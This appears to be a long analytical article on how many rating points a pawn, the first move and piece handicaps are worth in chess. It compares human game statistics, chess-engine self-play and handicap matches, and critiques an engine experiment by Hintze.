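| Rating of both players | Slope | Expected score when one pawn ahead | Rating value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.57 | 64% | 99 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 71% | 155 |
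| 2,400 | 1.28 | 78% | 223 |
| 2,800 | 1.75 | 85% | 304 |

These hypothetical figures show that a large change in rating value can look modest on a graph of scores. Each step of 400 rating points moves the score by only about 7 percentage points, but the rating value of the pawn triples from top to bottom. Regan's 2015 remark also came just before a comparison with a much stronger effect. When one player is rated substantially higher, the whole curve shifts sideways, and a 150-point lead raises the score in an equal position from 50% to 70%.

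The slope is a serious problem for Regan because he wants to infer a player's rating from the quality of the moves. To do that with expected scores, he has to choose between the engine's curve, the player's own and that of some standard player. Small errors in the conversion matter, since he estimates that a 5% uncertainty in the scale of the evaluations corresponds to 70 rating points for a 2,000 player. The 2015 and 2025 statements agree on the direction, and "only a little" fairly describes the graph, but neither statement establishes how fast the rating value rises.

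Regan states exact slopes only for the 2,000 level and plots the rest, but the 2014 paper allows a rough estimate for stronger players. It used 10,317 games from 2010 to 2012, mostly from tournaments with an average rating above 2,450. In those games, a player rated 150 points higher could make up for a disadvantage of 0.60 to 0.70 pawns on the scales of Komodo, Houdini and Rybka. Among 2,000 players, 150 points correspond to 0.96 pawns on Komodo's scale. Dividing 150 by these evaluations gives a pawn a value of 156 points at the 2,000 level and 214 to 250 in the stronger tournaments, a rise of 37% to 60%. Kaufman's quadratic rule would predict a rise of 56% between 2,000 and 2,500.

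The same comparison with Stockfish shows almost no rise, because 150 points correspond to about one pawn in both samples. The results differ because the two engines' scales changed relative to each other. In 2014, Stockfish's evaluations were about 1.5 times as large as Komodo's, but by 2016 the two were within 5% of each other for 2,000 players. Regan writes that early versions of Stockfish were notorious for their inflated scale, which suggests that Stockfish changed more and the Komodo comparison is better. If Komodo's evaluations also grew between those versions, the true rise is smaller than 37% to 60%.

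The slope also does not rise smoothly. When Regan pooled four neighbouring levels at a time, the slope for players rated 2,200 to 2,350 was far from the trend line with both engines, even though that group had more than 500,000 positions. The slope for 2,600 to 2,750 was lower than the preceding group's. He could not explain either irregularity, but he suspected that the engines differ in how they value the inferior moves that humans tend to play, and those moves change with rating. The ratio of Komodo's slope to Stockfish's also varied between 0.96 and 1.06 across the levels, so part of the pattern comes from the engine rather than the players.

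### Grandmasters and strong amateurs

Two more recent curves allow a direct calculation in rating points. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the chess statistics blogger jk_182 analysed about 4,500 classical games from top tournaments, large open events and the Chess Olympiad. He kept games in which one player was rated over 2,500 and the players were less than 50 points apart. The best-fitting slope was 0.7545 per pawn. The Lichess formula, which comes from rapid games between members rated around 2,300 on the site, has a slope of only 0.3682 per pawn.

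For grandmasters who are one pawn ahead, e^(−0.7545) is 0.470, and 1/1.470 is 68.0%. Dividing 0.680 by 0.320 gives 2.13, and 400 times the logarithm of 2.13 is 131 points. The same steps for larger leads, and for the Lichess curve, complete the comparison:

| Evaluation | Grandmasters' score | Rating value | Score on the Lichess curve | Rating value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 68% | 131 | 59% | 64 |
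| +2 | 82% | 262 | 68% | 128 |
| +3 | 91% | 393 | 75% | 192 |

The grandmaster figure for +3 is somewhat too high. Even grandmasters fail to win some winning positions, and jk_182 found that the logistic curve overestimates their scores from about +3. He replaced it with a curve that rises more gradually.

On these curves, an advantage is worth twice as many rating points to a grandmaster as to a strong Lichess member. Skill probably accounts for only part of the difference. Under Kaufman's quadratic rule, an advantage should be worth twice as much to players who average 2,600 as to players who average about 1,820. Players rated 2,300 on Lichess are probably stronger than 1,820, even after allowing for the site's different scale. The grandmasters also had hours for their games, while the Lichess members played rapid chess, and extra time helps the player who is ahead.

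The grandmasters' 131 points per pawn is lower than the 147 that Regan's curve gives for players rated 2,000, but this doesn't show a fall with skill, because the slopes are comparable only within each project. The two projects used versions of Stockfish from different years and seem to have counted differently. Regan includes every position, so a lead that lasts for 30 moves counts 30 times, and leads that last usually end in wins. jk_182 describes his figures as scores in games where a player reached a given advantage.

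### Online games from 1,200 to 2,400

jk_182 also compared amateurs with each other on one site. In *How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games*, he took Lichess players rated about 1,200, 1,600, 2,000, 2,200 and 2,400, with 3,000 games for each level at each of six time limits. He noted the evaluation on move 10 and recorded who won.

The contrast between ratings is largest in games with one minute per player for the whole game. At 1,200, a lead of six pawns, which is more than a rook by Kaufman's evaluations, was just enough to score 60%, the equivalent of only 70 rating points. At 2,400, the players with the biggest leads scored about as well as in games of three or five minutes, where scores levelled off at 85% to 90%, the equivalent of 300 to 380 points. The sample at 2,400 is small because players at that level are rarely so far behind after ten moves, but chance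 is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The curves also differ in shape. They are nearly straight at ratings of 1,200 and 1,600, and the first clear plateau appears around 2,000. A logistic curve with a low slope looks nearly straight because even a lead of several pawns is still in the middle of the curve, where extra material keeps adding to the score. Stronger players' curves level off sooner because these players already win most games from a smaller lead.

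The differences look smaller in his later post, *How the Evaluation and Clock impact Results of Blitz Games*. He used three months of Lichess games between players rated within 100 points of each other, with three minutes per player and no added time. He found the curves for different ratings "pretty similar" overall. Weaker players converted less well mainly when they were between one and six pawns ahead.

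Time trouble probably explains some of this similarity. When both players at 2,200 had less than five seconds left, who was winning on the board hardly affected the result. In the earlier post, players rated 2,200 and above converted leads better in games that add seconds after each move, and at 2,400 leads of one to four pawns were much easier to win with five minutes plus three seconds per move. Added seconds made no such difference at 1,200, 1,600 or 2,000. Blitz without added time therefore seems to hold back strong players most, and a study that uses only such games will underestimate how much better they convert leads than weaker players do.

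### The advantage of moving first

White's first move is the smallest head start in chess, and nearly every recorded game includes it. Berg estimates that it is worth 35 points for humans and 39 for programs, which suggests that its value hardly changes over a very wide range of skill.

There is less evidence about weaker players. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that White scored 51.5% between equally rated players on Lichess, from a data set of 8.99 million games. That is equivalent to only 10 Elo points. But the games had all reached opening positions that Stockfish evaluates as about equal, so White may already have lost most of the usual advantage. The score also changes with the time limit.

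The conversion curves give another estimate of the first move's value in rating points. In the discussion of *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, jk_182 puts White's starting advantage at about +0.2, which is worth 26 points at the grandmaster slope and 13 at the Lichess slope. Both results are close enough to the measured values to suggest that the first move is worth more to strong humans than to online amateurs, although neither the players nor the time limits match exactly.

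Draws help explain why the value then stops growing. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, examined 4.78 million games and found that weak players rarely draw, while the strongest draw about half their games. Every draw pulls White's score towards 50%. The table below combines Berg's values for the first move with his range of draw rates, on the assumption that the value is the same throughout each range. The last column counts only White's wins and losses.

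| Players | Draws | White wins | White loses | Value of first move | Value without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 2,000 and above | 35% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 35 | 54 |
| Humans, 2,000 and above | 55% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 35 | 79 |
| Programs, above 2,900 | 46% | 32.6% | 21.4% | 39 | 73 |
| Programs, above 2,900 | 84% | 13.6% | 2.4% | 39 | 301 |

White wins about 1.4 games for every loss in the first row and more than five in the last. The first move matters far more to decisive games in the last row, but those games are so rare that its rating value barely changes. Regan found the same with larger advantages. When he removed drawn games from his data, the slope changed even more with rating.

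Acher and Esnault's data also include about 120,000 games in which White was rated above 2,600. White won more than 55,000 of these, drew 50,000 and lost only 15,000, for a score of about 67%, or 120 rating points. This score is a poor measure of the first move's value because Acher and Esnault did not match the opponents by rating, and many of the White players faced someone weaker.

Counting only wins can also make weaker players look better at converting an advantage. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), humans who were at least one pawn ahead after 20 moves by each side won about 71% of the time, compared with 59% for engines. This does not mean that humans convert better, because engines save more draws when they are behind, and "at least one pawn" also covers the much larger leads that human blunders create.

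### A lead won in play and odds given at the start

Two players with the same rating may not play equally well on a given day, and the one who gets ahead during the game is more likely to be the one in better form. If the leader is playing 30 rating points better than the opponent, then 30 of the 147 points that Regan's curve assigns to a pawn come from the leader's better form rather than the extra pawn. A player who receives odds starts with the extra material regardless of form.

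jk_182 may have found a trace of this in blitz. At an evaluation of about −0.5, White scored much worse than the Lichess formula predicts. He suggests that White normally starts with a small advantage, so a white player who is slightly behind has probably been outplayed already.

It is hard to tell whether form distorts the comparison between levels. Masters often gain an advantage through a series of slightly better moves, which is good evidence that they are playing better, while a beginner may gain a piece through one careless move by the opponent. This difference would inflate the masters' slope and exaggerate the rise. But weak players' ratings are often less reliable, so when one weak player leads another, the lead may reflect a real difference in strength that their ratings miss, which would have the opposite effect.

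An engine's evaluation also differs from material on the board because it assumes nearly perfect play by both sides. A position may be worth +3 only because the player can win a knight with four exact moves, and two players rated 1,200 will probably both miss them. The advantage hardly exists for these players, yet the position counts in the +3 group and lowers the average score at that rating. Everybody can see an extra knight at the start of the game. Conversion curves therefore probably understate what material is worth to weak players, and so overstate how steeply its value rises with rating.

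Strong players have a milder form of the same problem. A reader of jk_182's post on grandmasters objected that a positional advantage of +3 can vanish after two inaccurate moves, whereas a player who is a piece up usually wins. jk_182 agreed that the distinction matters but thought it would be hard to apply. If the evaluation is +3 because an unprotected piece is about to be captured, he would want to count that as material too, which would require deciding how simple a tactic must be to qualify.

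Odds also differ from advantages that arise during play because the receiver has to protect the extra material for the whole game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared Lichess players rated 1,500 to 1,520 with an engine set to 1,500 and found that both convert advantages better when they arise later. An average over all stages of the game would then overstate the value of odds at that level. Regan and colleagues found little difference between the stages until well past move 40, but their players were much stronger. If timing matters mainly to weak players, correcting for it would make the value of odds rise more steeply with skill, which is the opposite of the effect of correcting for tactics that weak players miss.

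Large leads are the hardest to study this way. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that about 64% of some 9,500 positions were within one pawn of equality. Strong players also tend to resign when they lose a piece for nothing, so the positions at +5 or +10 come from games in which the losing side saw a reason to continue, such as an attack or an opponent short of time. Games resigned earlier are also losses, but they add no positions to the groups with the highest evaluations. The curve may therefore make a rook or a queen look less decisive among strong players than it would be at the start of a game.

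In an odds game, the player with the extra material is usually the weaker one. Regan and colleagues found that the lower-rated player in a game makes notably larger errors when ahead. An odds receiver is ahead from the first move, so a slope from games between equals may overestimate how well the receiver will convert the advantage. In the same data, a 150-point rating difference mostly shifted the curve sideways without changing its shape, so for small handicaps the equal-player slope should still predict the break-even gap fairly well. That may not hold for a knight, where Kaufman once put the gap at about 600 points, four times as large.

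## What a pawn is worth between chess engines

The equal-player value is easy to measure directly with engines. The same program plays both sides, one side starts without a pawn, and the match can run for hundreds of games without either side going out of form. Estimates from computer games rose from about 100 rating points per pawn in 2007 to about 400 ten years later, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

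### 100 points in 2007

Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan produced the early figure in December 2007 from 405,460 games between computers. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, they looked only at material. Whenever a game had gone exactly five plies (single moves by either player) without a capture, they added its final result to a table under the pieces then on the board. This rule presumably excluded positions in the middle of an exchange, when one side is only briefly ahead. They entered each result twice, once from each side, because they assumed material is worth the same to White and Black.

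They then converted each set of pieces into a lead of P pawns, counting a knight as 4, a bishop as 4.1, a rook as 6 and a queen as 12. Their fitted curve is

W = 1 / (1 + 10^(−P/4))

Here W is the expected score, since it has to be 50% when material is equal. A lead of one pawn gives 64%. Putting W into the inverse Elo formula gives the rating value R:

R = 400 × log10(10^(P/4)) = 100 × P

A pawn is therefore worth 100 points, a knight 400 and a queen 1,200. The formula does not include the programs' strength, so it cannot show whether these values change with skill.

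Counting material also groups together very different positions. A program that is a pawn behind may have given it up for an attack or reached an endgame it can easily draw. Kaufman (2024) points out in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You* that an extra pawn in a simple endgame can be easier to win with than an extra queen in the middlegame. This grouping may be why the 2007 figure is lower than the 147 points that Regan's curve gives for humans rated 2,000, even though many programs at the time were much stronger. Regan used engine evaluations, which take an attack or a drawn endgame into account.

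Removing a pawn before the game avoids the problem. H. G. Muller wrote in *piece value* that when two equal programs play, the side with the extra pawn typically scores about 68%. He counted 7 rating points for each percentage point above 50, which gives about 125 points. The full Elo formula gives 131. He named no programs or time limits, but his estimate is a better starting point for comparison than the 2007 formula because it uses the same kind of handicap as the later engine matches.

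### Komodo's matches against itself

In 2017, Kaufman, posting as lkaufman, had Komodo play roughly 400 games against itself at each of several handicaps. Each side had ten minutes plus three seconds per move and used a single processor thread. He turned off contempt, a setting that makes an engine avoid draws against opponents it considers weaker. The scores in the table are derived from his rating differences.

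| Handicap | Rating value | Odds giver's score | Komodo's evaluation of the receiver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White starts without the f-pawn | 390 | 9.6% | 1.00 |
| Black starts without the f-pawn | 668 | 2.1% | 1.45 |
| Black starts without the f-pawn and White gets a free move | 931 | 0.5% | 2.30 |
| White starts without the c- and f-pawns | 831 | 0.8% | 1.77 |
| White gives a rook for a knight | 619 | 2.8% | 1.36 |

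In the first match, the side without the pawn scored about 38 points in 400 games. If all of those points came from draws, its opponent won about 81% of the games and drew the rest.

The first two rows differ only in who moves first. The giver does in the first row and the receiver in the second, so the average of the two, 529 points, is the value of the f-pawn alone. Half the difference between them, 139 points, is the value of moving first, far more than the 39 points Berg found in ordinary games between programs. When one side is already a pawn ahead, a small extra advantage turns many draws into wins, but most games from a level position remain drawn. The free move in the third row adds another 263 points, which is close to twice 139, as it should be if a whole extra turn is worth twice as much as moving first.

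Kaufman also multiplied each of Komodo's evaluations by 440, which gave values within about 80 points of every match result. That 440 points per pawn of evaluation is almost three times the 156 that his table implies for humans rated 2,000, though the evaluation scales differ. With Komodo at 3,400, his quadratic rule puts a pawn at 289 points and pawn and move at 578, which are 101 and 90 points below the match results.

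In the same discussion, Kai Laskos warned that 400 games are too few for handicaps above 800 points. White scored about 3.3 points in the 831-point match, and one more win for White would have lowered the estimate by 45 points. The standard error of that estimate is between 70 and 95 points, depending on how many of White's points came from draws, compared with 20 to 30 points for the 390-point result. The difference between one pawn and two is much too large to be due to chance, but the exact value of two pawns is uncertain.

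A 400-game match is too short to measure the rating value of a knight handicap. Kaufman estimated it at 1,461 points from an evaluation of 3.32 pawns. At that value, the side giving the knight would score about one point in 4,500 games, so it would most likely lose all 400 and the match would give no finite rating difference.

### Stockfish without a knight

For large handicaps, Muller recommended looking for the rating gap at which two programs with well-known ratings would break even. Ed Schröder did this with knight odds in June 2020, and Kaufman (2020) discusses the results in *Stockfish Handicap Matches*. Stockfish 11, with a list rating of 3,537, played 200 games against each of five older engines, and Komodo 14 then played the same opponents.

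| Odds receiver | List rating | Score against Stockfish 11 | Score against Komodo 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | 2,646 | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| ProDeo 2.2 | 2,770 | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Fruit 2.3 | 2,783 | 42.3% | 46.8% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,684 | 33.0% | 30.3% |
| Ruffian 2 | 2,608 | 31.5% | 21.8% |

Stockfish scored 57.4% overall, which corresponds to a 52-point rating advantage. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2,698, so it would break even against an opponent rated about 2,750, which is about 787 points below its own rating. Without the handicap, a player with that lead should score 99%. Kaufman also arrived at 2,750, although some of the versions tested did not exactly match those on the rating list. Schröder's summary of 6,000 games, cited in a later exchange between Kaufman and another forum member, puts the break-even rating nearer 2,700.

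Kaufman compared this with the equal-player value. He had Komodo 14 play itself from 1,000 opening positions in which White lacked a knight, with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. White won one game, drew one and lost 998. Kaufman put the difference at 1,139 points; the formula used here gives 1,129. Christopher Whittington, who had prepared the positions, objected that the Elo scale cannot handle such extreme results. A second win for White would have reduced the value to 1,040. Kaufman agreed that the margin of error was large, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a gap of 787.

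If a handicap is worth more to stronger players, the equal-player value should be larger than the giver's break-even gap, since Schröder's receivers were hundreds of points weaker than Stockfish. At a rating of 3,537, Kaufman's quadratic rule puts the equal-player value of a knight at about 1,560 points and the break-even gap at about 1,110. That is a large difference, but the rule overestimates the break-even gap by more than 300 points.

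Kaufman suggested that giving odds is harder against "someone who knows everything you know" than against a player with different skills. When Komodo plays itself, the receiver finds most of the traps the giver can set. An older engine may miss them because it searches less deeply or misjudges the position. Kaufman adds in *13 years of computer chess* that older programs do not change their strategy when they are far ahead. They still choose moves that raise their evaluation by a hundredth of a pawn, even if those moves make the game very complicated and a simple position would be easier to win.

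Schröder and Whittington doubted that the old engines failed to account for the value of exchanges. Most engines give pieces and pawns different values in the middlegame and the endgame, and Whittington argued that this is enough to make them exchange when ahead. He thought Stockfish might be better at keeping the position complicated. Schröder wondered whether style mattered, because Benjamin, an attacking version of ProDeo, did slightly better than ProDeo against Stockfish despite being rated 124 points lower. But ProDeo did slightly better against Komodo, and with margins of error of more than 40 rating points for each engine, neither result is strong evidence about the two styles. Fruit 2.1 and Ruffian did too poorly for chance to explain, which shows that an engine's list rating only roughly predicts how well it will use an extra knight.

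The break-even gap may also be larger than the 787 points on the rating list, because Berg found that the favourite does better than predicted in games between programs. A high contempt setting would reduce the gap. Kaufman expected both Stockfish and Komodo to score much better with one, and Stockfish would then break even with an opponent rated above 2,750.

In another series, against three engines rated about 2,900, Schröder quadrupled the thinking time for both sides. Stockfish's score fell from 44.9% to 40.3%. Cheng4's score rose from 64% to 73% and Bobcat's from 61% to 70%, while Crafty's fell from 40% to 36%, a change that could easily be luck. Overall, the extra time seems to have helped the engines receiving the handicap, which fits the idea that a handicap is worth more when the play is better.

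### What +1.00 means now

An engine's evaluation of a missing pawn is no longer a reliable substitute for these matches. Kaufman's multiplier of 440 worked for Komodo in 2017, but evaluations became less closely tied to material after engines began using small neural networks to judge positions, around 2020. According to Kaufman, Stockfish 15 could evaluate an ordinary extra pawn in the opening at +2.00 or more.

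Stockfish 15.1 introduced the present scale, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and other leading engines adopted it. With perfect play, a position between 0 and +1.00 is more likely to be a draw, and one above +1.00 is more likely to be a win. Kaufman thinks that at the level of the best grandmasters, a lead of about 0.7 of a pawn gives a 50% chance of winning. A clean extra pawn should therefore show as about +1.4 (1/0.7).

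Stockfish applies the 50% rule at move 32, Komodo applies it in the opening, and Leela Chess Zero applies it throughout the game. Stockfish's developers fit their scale to test games with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, according to Engler (2023), in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*. In an exchange with kinderchocolate, in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, Feh notes that the testing system counts a game as won once the evaluation stays at four pawns for a few plies, so the wins include a few games that would have ended in draws.

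The new scale cannot show a change in the value of +1.00, because the developers keep +1.00 fixed at a 50% chance of winning. According to NextChessMove's record of the change, they will have to refit the scale from time to time to do this. If a pawn becomes more decisive as engines improve, the evaluation of the starting position without that pawn should rise instead. That evaluation is still only a prediction, which a match would test directly.

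### Leela's adjustment for the players' ratings

Leela Chess Zero's neural network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. It learned these from its own games, so they do not apply to two club players in the same position. In July 2023, the Leela Chess Zero project announced a feature that adjusts the three chances to the players' ratings, accounting separately for how accurately they play and for the difference between their ratings.

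The calculation uses two numbers, which we can call the evaluation μ and the spread s. If W is the chance of winning and L the chance of losing, then

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s)) and L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

At μ = 1, W is 50% whatever the value of s, which gives the same meaning of +1.00 as in Stockfish. Solving the two equations gives

s = 2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1))

μ = (ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)) / (ln(1/L − 1) + ln(1/W − 1))

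Leela's developers published the formula for s in March 2023 as a measure of how sharp a position is, and *wdl and centipawn transition everywhere notes* quotes it. Ajedrecista's *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* traces the formula to an older rating model, in which a parameter sets how large a lead a player needs to win half the games. The larger that lead, the smaller s is and the more games end in draws.

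To simulate weaker players, the engine keeps μ fixed and increases s. Suppose the network predicts 40% wins, 50% draws and 10% losses. Then s is 0.77, μ is 0.69 and the expected score is 65%, worth 108 rating points. Doubling s changes the prediction to 45% wins, 30% draws and 25% losses. The leader wins slightly more often, but the expected score falls to 60%, worth 70 points, because weaker players lose more often from a leading position.

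The next table converts three fixed evaluations into rating points using the formulas. The draws column refers to a level position between equal players.

| Spread s | Draws | Rating value of +0.7 | Rating value of +1.0 | Rating value of +1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 57 | 82 | 115 |
| 1 | 46% | 97 | 139 | 198 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 116 | 183 | 289 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 82 | 191 | 415 |

At +1.4, Kaufman's figure for a clean pawn, the rating value rises steadily with accuracy. At +1.0, it levels off near 191 points. At +0.7, it rises and then falls because very accurate players draw most of these games. This effect matters for small handicaps near perfect play. The table also explains why the first move was worth so much in Komodo's matches. With a spread of 0.25, an extra 0.2 is worth 11 points in a level position but 120 points when it raises the advantage from +1.2 to +1.4.

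The rows roughly represent levels of skill, since a draw rate of 46% is within Berg's range for strong humans and 76% is within his range for programs. Under the model, a clean pawn is therefore worth about 200 rating points between strong humans and 290 between modern programs. At a draw rate of 76%, the missing f-pawn would need an evaluation of about +1.7 to be worth Kaufman's 390 points. Leela evaluates the loss of a white centre pawn at only about +1.00, though White's first move makes up for part of that loss.

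The model also assumes that a missing pawn has the same μ for everyone and that players differ only in accuracy. According to Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), the developers' first model relating accuracy to ratings suited engines playing from nearly decisive openings but failed for players below 2,800. To simulate a game between players rated 2,700 and 2,300, users of the 2023 version had to enter 2,750 and 2,550. The next version corrected this and accepted ratings as low as 1,500. In both versions, the same rating difference affects the evaluation less when the players are stronger, so a fixed handicap offsets a larger rating difference at higher levels. This matches the pattern in Kaufman's table, but it is partly a consequence of how the developers built the model.

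### Skill, definitions and draws

Most of the rise from 100 to about 400 points probably comes from stronger play, and only a small part seems to come from different definitions of a pawn. Muller's estimate is the most useful check. He also considered a pawn removed before the game and put its value at about 130 points. If that was typical of the programs he knew, measuring a handicap at the start instead of a lead during play accounts for about 30 points of the rise. Komodo's 390 is three times Muller's figure. The gap is wider if Muller's score averaged games with both colours, since the comparable figure for Komodo is then 529.

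Self-play adds to the rise. The games that Fischer and Kannan collected were presumably mostly between different programs, where one engine could recover a pawn by exploiting a weakness that the other did not share. Komodo has no such advantage when it plays a copy of itself. The knight matches suggest that this effect can be large, but they compare equal players with very unequal ones, so they cannot separate it from the effect of skill. A pawn-odds match between two different engines of equal strength would help separate the two effects, but none of these results includes one.

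Thinking time is harder to separate from skill because more time makes an engine stronger. In *Two Pawn Handicap*, a contributor found that Komodo gained 271 rating points when its time doubled from 1.5 to 3 seconds per game, and another 167 when it doubled again. The same program is therefore a much stronger player with ten minutes than with ten seconds. Faster computers have a similar effect.

Draws lower the rating value of a handicap as long as the defender can usually hold the game. Once a missing pawn is enough to lose most games, greater accuracy raises the value by removing the defender's draws as well as the occasional lucky win. A pawn was already enough in 2017, when the side without the f-pawn scored less than 10% in Komodo's games. The large increase therefore applies to handicaps of about a pawn or more, and is little evidence about smaller ones such as the first move.

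The direction agrees with Kaufman's estimates and the human game databases, although an engine experiment by Hintze found the opposite trend. The evidence for the factor of four is much weaker. That figure comes from comparing an average over an old collection of games with a result for one pawn, one engine and one time limit. In Kaufman's matches, the value of that pawn changed by 278 points when the other side gave the handicap.

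## An engine experiment that found the opposite trend

In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), Arend Hintze reported that a weak engine generally loses more rating points from a missing piece than a strong one does. This contradicts Kaufman's estimates, the human databases and most of the engine matches. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Hintze calls its results "a well-informed hypothesis and not the final answer".

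### 420 versions of Stockfish

Hintze wanted to know which pieces a strong player should remove to give a weaker one a fair game. Too few humans play odds games to answer this, so he used Stockfish 11 instead. He varied its strength by setting its search depth, roughly the number of plies it looks ahead, from 1 to 20. At each depth it played the move it scored highest, with no time limit.

Hintze combined the 20 depths with 21 sets of missing pieces, from none to a queen, a bishop and a knight together. Each of the resulting 420 setups played every other one nine times with each colour, for a total of about 1.6 million games. To reduce the influence of memorised openings, he started every game from a random Fischer 960 position, in which the pieces behind the pawns stand in one of 960 shuffled orders.

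He then used the results to simulate tournaments. Every setup started with a rating of 1,200. A program repeatedly picked two setups at random, generated a result with probabilities based on their 18-game record against each other, and adjusted both ratings slightly. After ten million simulated games, some ratings had reached 40,000 and others had fallen below −5,000. A setup that had won all 18 games against another also won every simulated game between them, so the gap between their ratings could keep growing.

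To stop this, Hintze allowed only setups within 400 points of each other to meet, which brought the ratings into a range of about −2,500 to 5,000. He averaged 50 such tournaments. Averaging removes the randomness of the simulation, but it cannot add information missing from the 18 games between two setups. If one setup beat another 18–0, their ratings drift apart until the gap is 400 points and they stop meeting, whether the real difference is 500 points or 1,500. Their final ratings then depend on the opponents rated between them.

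### From tournament ratings to ordinary ones

A rating of 5,000 in this tournament can't be compared directly with ratings elsewhere, so Hintze needed a way to convert it. He first matched the 20 setups that had all their pieces against Stockfish's preset levels, which are meant to imitate ratings from 1,400 to 2,800. Each pairing played 200 games. For each preset, he fitted an S-shaped curve to find the depth at which the two sides were equally strong.

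This worked for depths 2 to 12. A straight line through the results reached about 3,400 at depth 20, which matched Stockfish 11's rating on a list of engines, so he used the line for all 20 depths. His converted ratings run from 1,614 at depth 1 to 3,332 at depth 20, an average increase of 90 points per ply.

Each of these 20 setups now had a tournament rating and an ordinary one. Hintze fitted a seventh-degree polynomial, a curve that can change direction up to six times, to the 20 pairs of ratings and used it to convert the ratings of the other 400 setups. The rating value of a knight at depth 12, for example, is the rating of depth 12 with all its pieces minus the rating of depth 12 without a knight. This measure is closest to the giver's break-even gap, because if depth 12 without a knight has the same rating as depth 8 with all its pieces, the two should play an even match.

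On this measure, shallow and deep setups lost more from missing pieces than those in the middle, though the loss generally shrank as depth increased. The differences are large. The axis on Hintze's graph of the losses runs to 4,000 points for setups rated below about 2,400, but only to 1,600 for those above 2,600.

Hintze found the result "somewhat counter-intuitive", because a strong player should make better use of an opponent's missing piece. He suggested that a shallow searcher gains more from the missing piece against other shallow searchers than a deep searcher does against its equals. Deep searchers also draw more games, and against a wider range of opponents. He also thought that Elo calculations exaggerate differences at both ends of the scale.

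Draws can hold down the value of a small handicap, as they do with the first move, but they are a poor explanation when the handicap is a knight or a queen. When Komodo played itself at knight odds, the side without the knight drew only one game in 1,000.

### How the conversion could create the trend

The largest losses come from the least reliable part of the conversion. The weakest setup that Hintze used to fit the polynomial was depth 1 with all its pieces. Without a piece, depth 1 has a tournament rating below all 20 fitted points, and the same is probably true of depth 2 or 3 without a queen. Outside the fitted range, a seventh-degree polynomial can rise or fall steeply. A loss of 4,000 points would put depth 1 at about −2,400. Deep setups avoid the problem because losing a piece moves them down into the fitted range.

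Hintze's straight line distorts the rest of the scale because it makes an extra ply of search worth about 90 points at every depth. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a page on Ed Schröder's website, Stockfish 9 plays a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. The extra ply was worth about 20 points at depths 1 and 2, around 200 at depths 5 to 9, and less than 50 at depths 18 and 19.

Suppose a handicap costs exactly 200 points at every depth, so that its value does not change with skill at all. By Schröder's figures, that is about one ply at depth 10, because depth 10 is 190 points stronger than depth 9. At depth 20 it is more than three plies. Counting each ply as 90.4 points, the average on Hintze's scale, gives the apparent loss:

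| Search depth | Assumed true loss | Equivalent in plies | Apparent loss on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.0 | 94 |
| 15 | 200 | 2.3 | 208 |
| 20 | 200 | 3.4 | 304 |

At depths 1 to 4, losing the 200 points would put the setup's rating below that of depth 1 with all its pieces, where the polynomial has to extrapolate. A handicap with a constant value would therefore appear to lower the rating of middling setups the least, which is the pattern Hintze reported.

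This does not prove that the conversion caused Hintze's result. Schröder used an earlier version of Stockfish, and Hintze's own matches against the presets suggested nearly equal steps from depth 2 to depth 12. But correcting the line with Schröder's figures would reduce the losses most for the shallowest setups, and the overall downward trend depends on those setups.

The presets may explain why the steps looked equal. According to the change note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), the developers set the levels using games with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. Each level performed close to its label, but the developers call the link to the outside rating list "a bit weak". Two older engines were 200 points apart in the test but are 300 apart on the list.

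Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, found a much larger distortion in Stockfish 15.1. They played three presets against each other with 10 milliseconds per move:

| Stronger preset | Weaker preset | Nominal gap | Stronger preset's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,350 | 650 | 100% | no finite value |
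| 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 93.8% | 470 |
| 2,500 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 93.9% | 474 |

No single rating scale fits all three results. The 2,500 preset lost 18 of its 400 games against the weakest preset, all by checkmate and mostly in long games. Stockfish limits its strength by sometimes choosing a worse move at random, and Flick and colleagues suggest that this may hurt its results more in long games. The very short thinking time may have made the problem worse. Hintze's preprint doesn't state the thinking time for its preset opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the problem affects his scale.

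Other engines' presets are no more dependable. In *UCI_Elo*, pedrox responds to a table in which engines set to 1,500 performed at ratings between 1,278 and 2,020, with margins of error above 100 points.

The top of Hintze's line is uncertain too. The rating of 3,400 comes from timed games, in which Stockfish does not stop at depth 20. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) rates Stockfish 8 at about 3,150 at depth 21. That is a different version, but if Stockfish 11 at depth 20 was also well below 3,400, the line should flatten near the top, and the deepest setups lost less rating than Hintze calculated. The fall between middling and deep setups would then be larger, so not every correction supports Kaufman's view.

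### A shallow engine is not a beginner

Kaufman's explanation is that beginners often blunder whole pieces, and even a perfect conversion would leave those players out. Stockfish at depth 1 still follows a series of captures to its end before it evaluates a position, so it rarely leaves a piece where the opponent can simply take it, although it misses slower threats. It is therefore fairly likely to keep an extra knight, while a beginner may lose the knight after a few moves.

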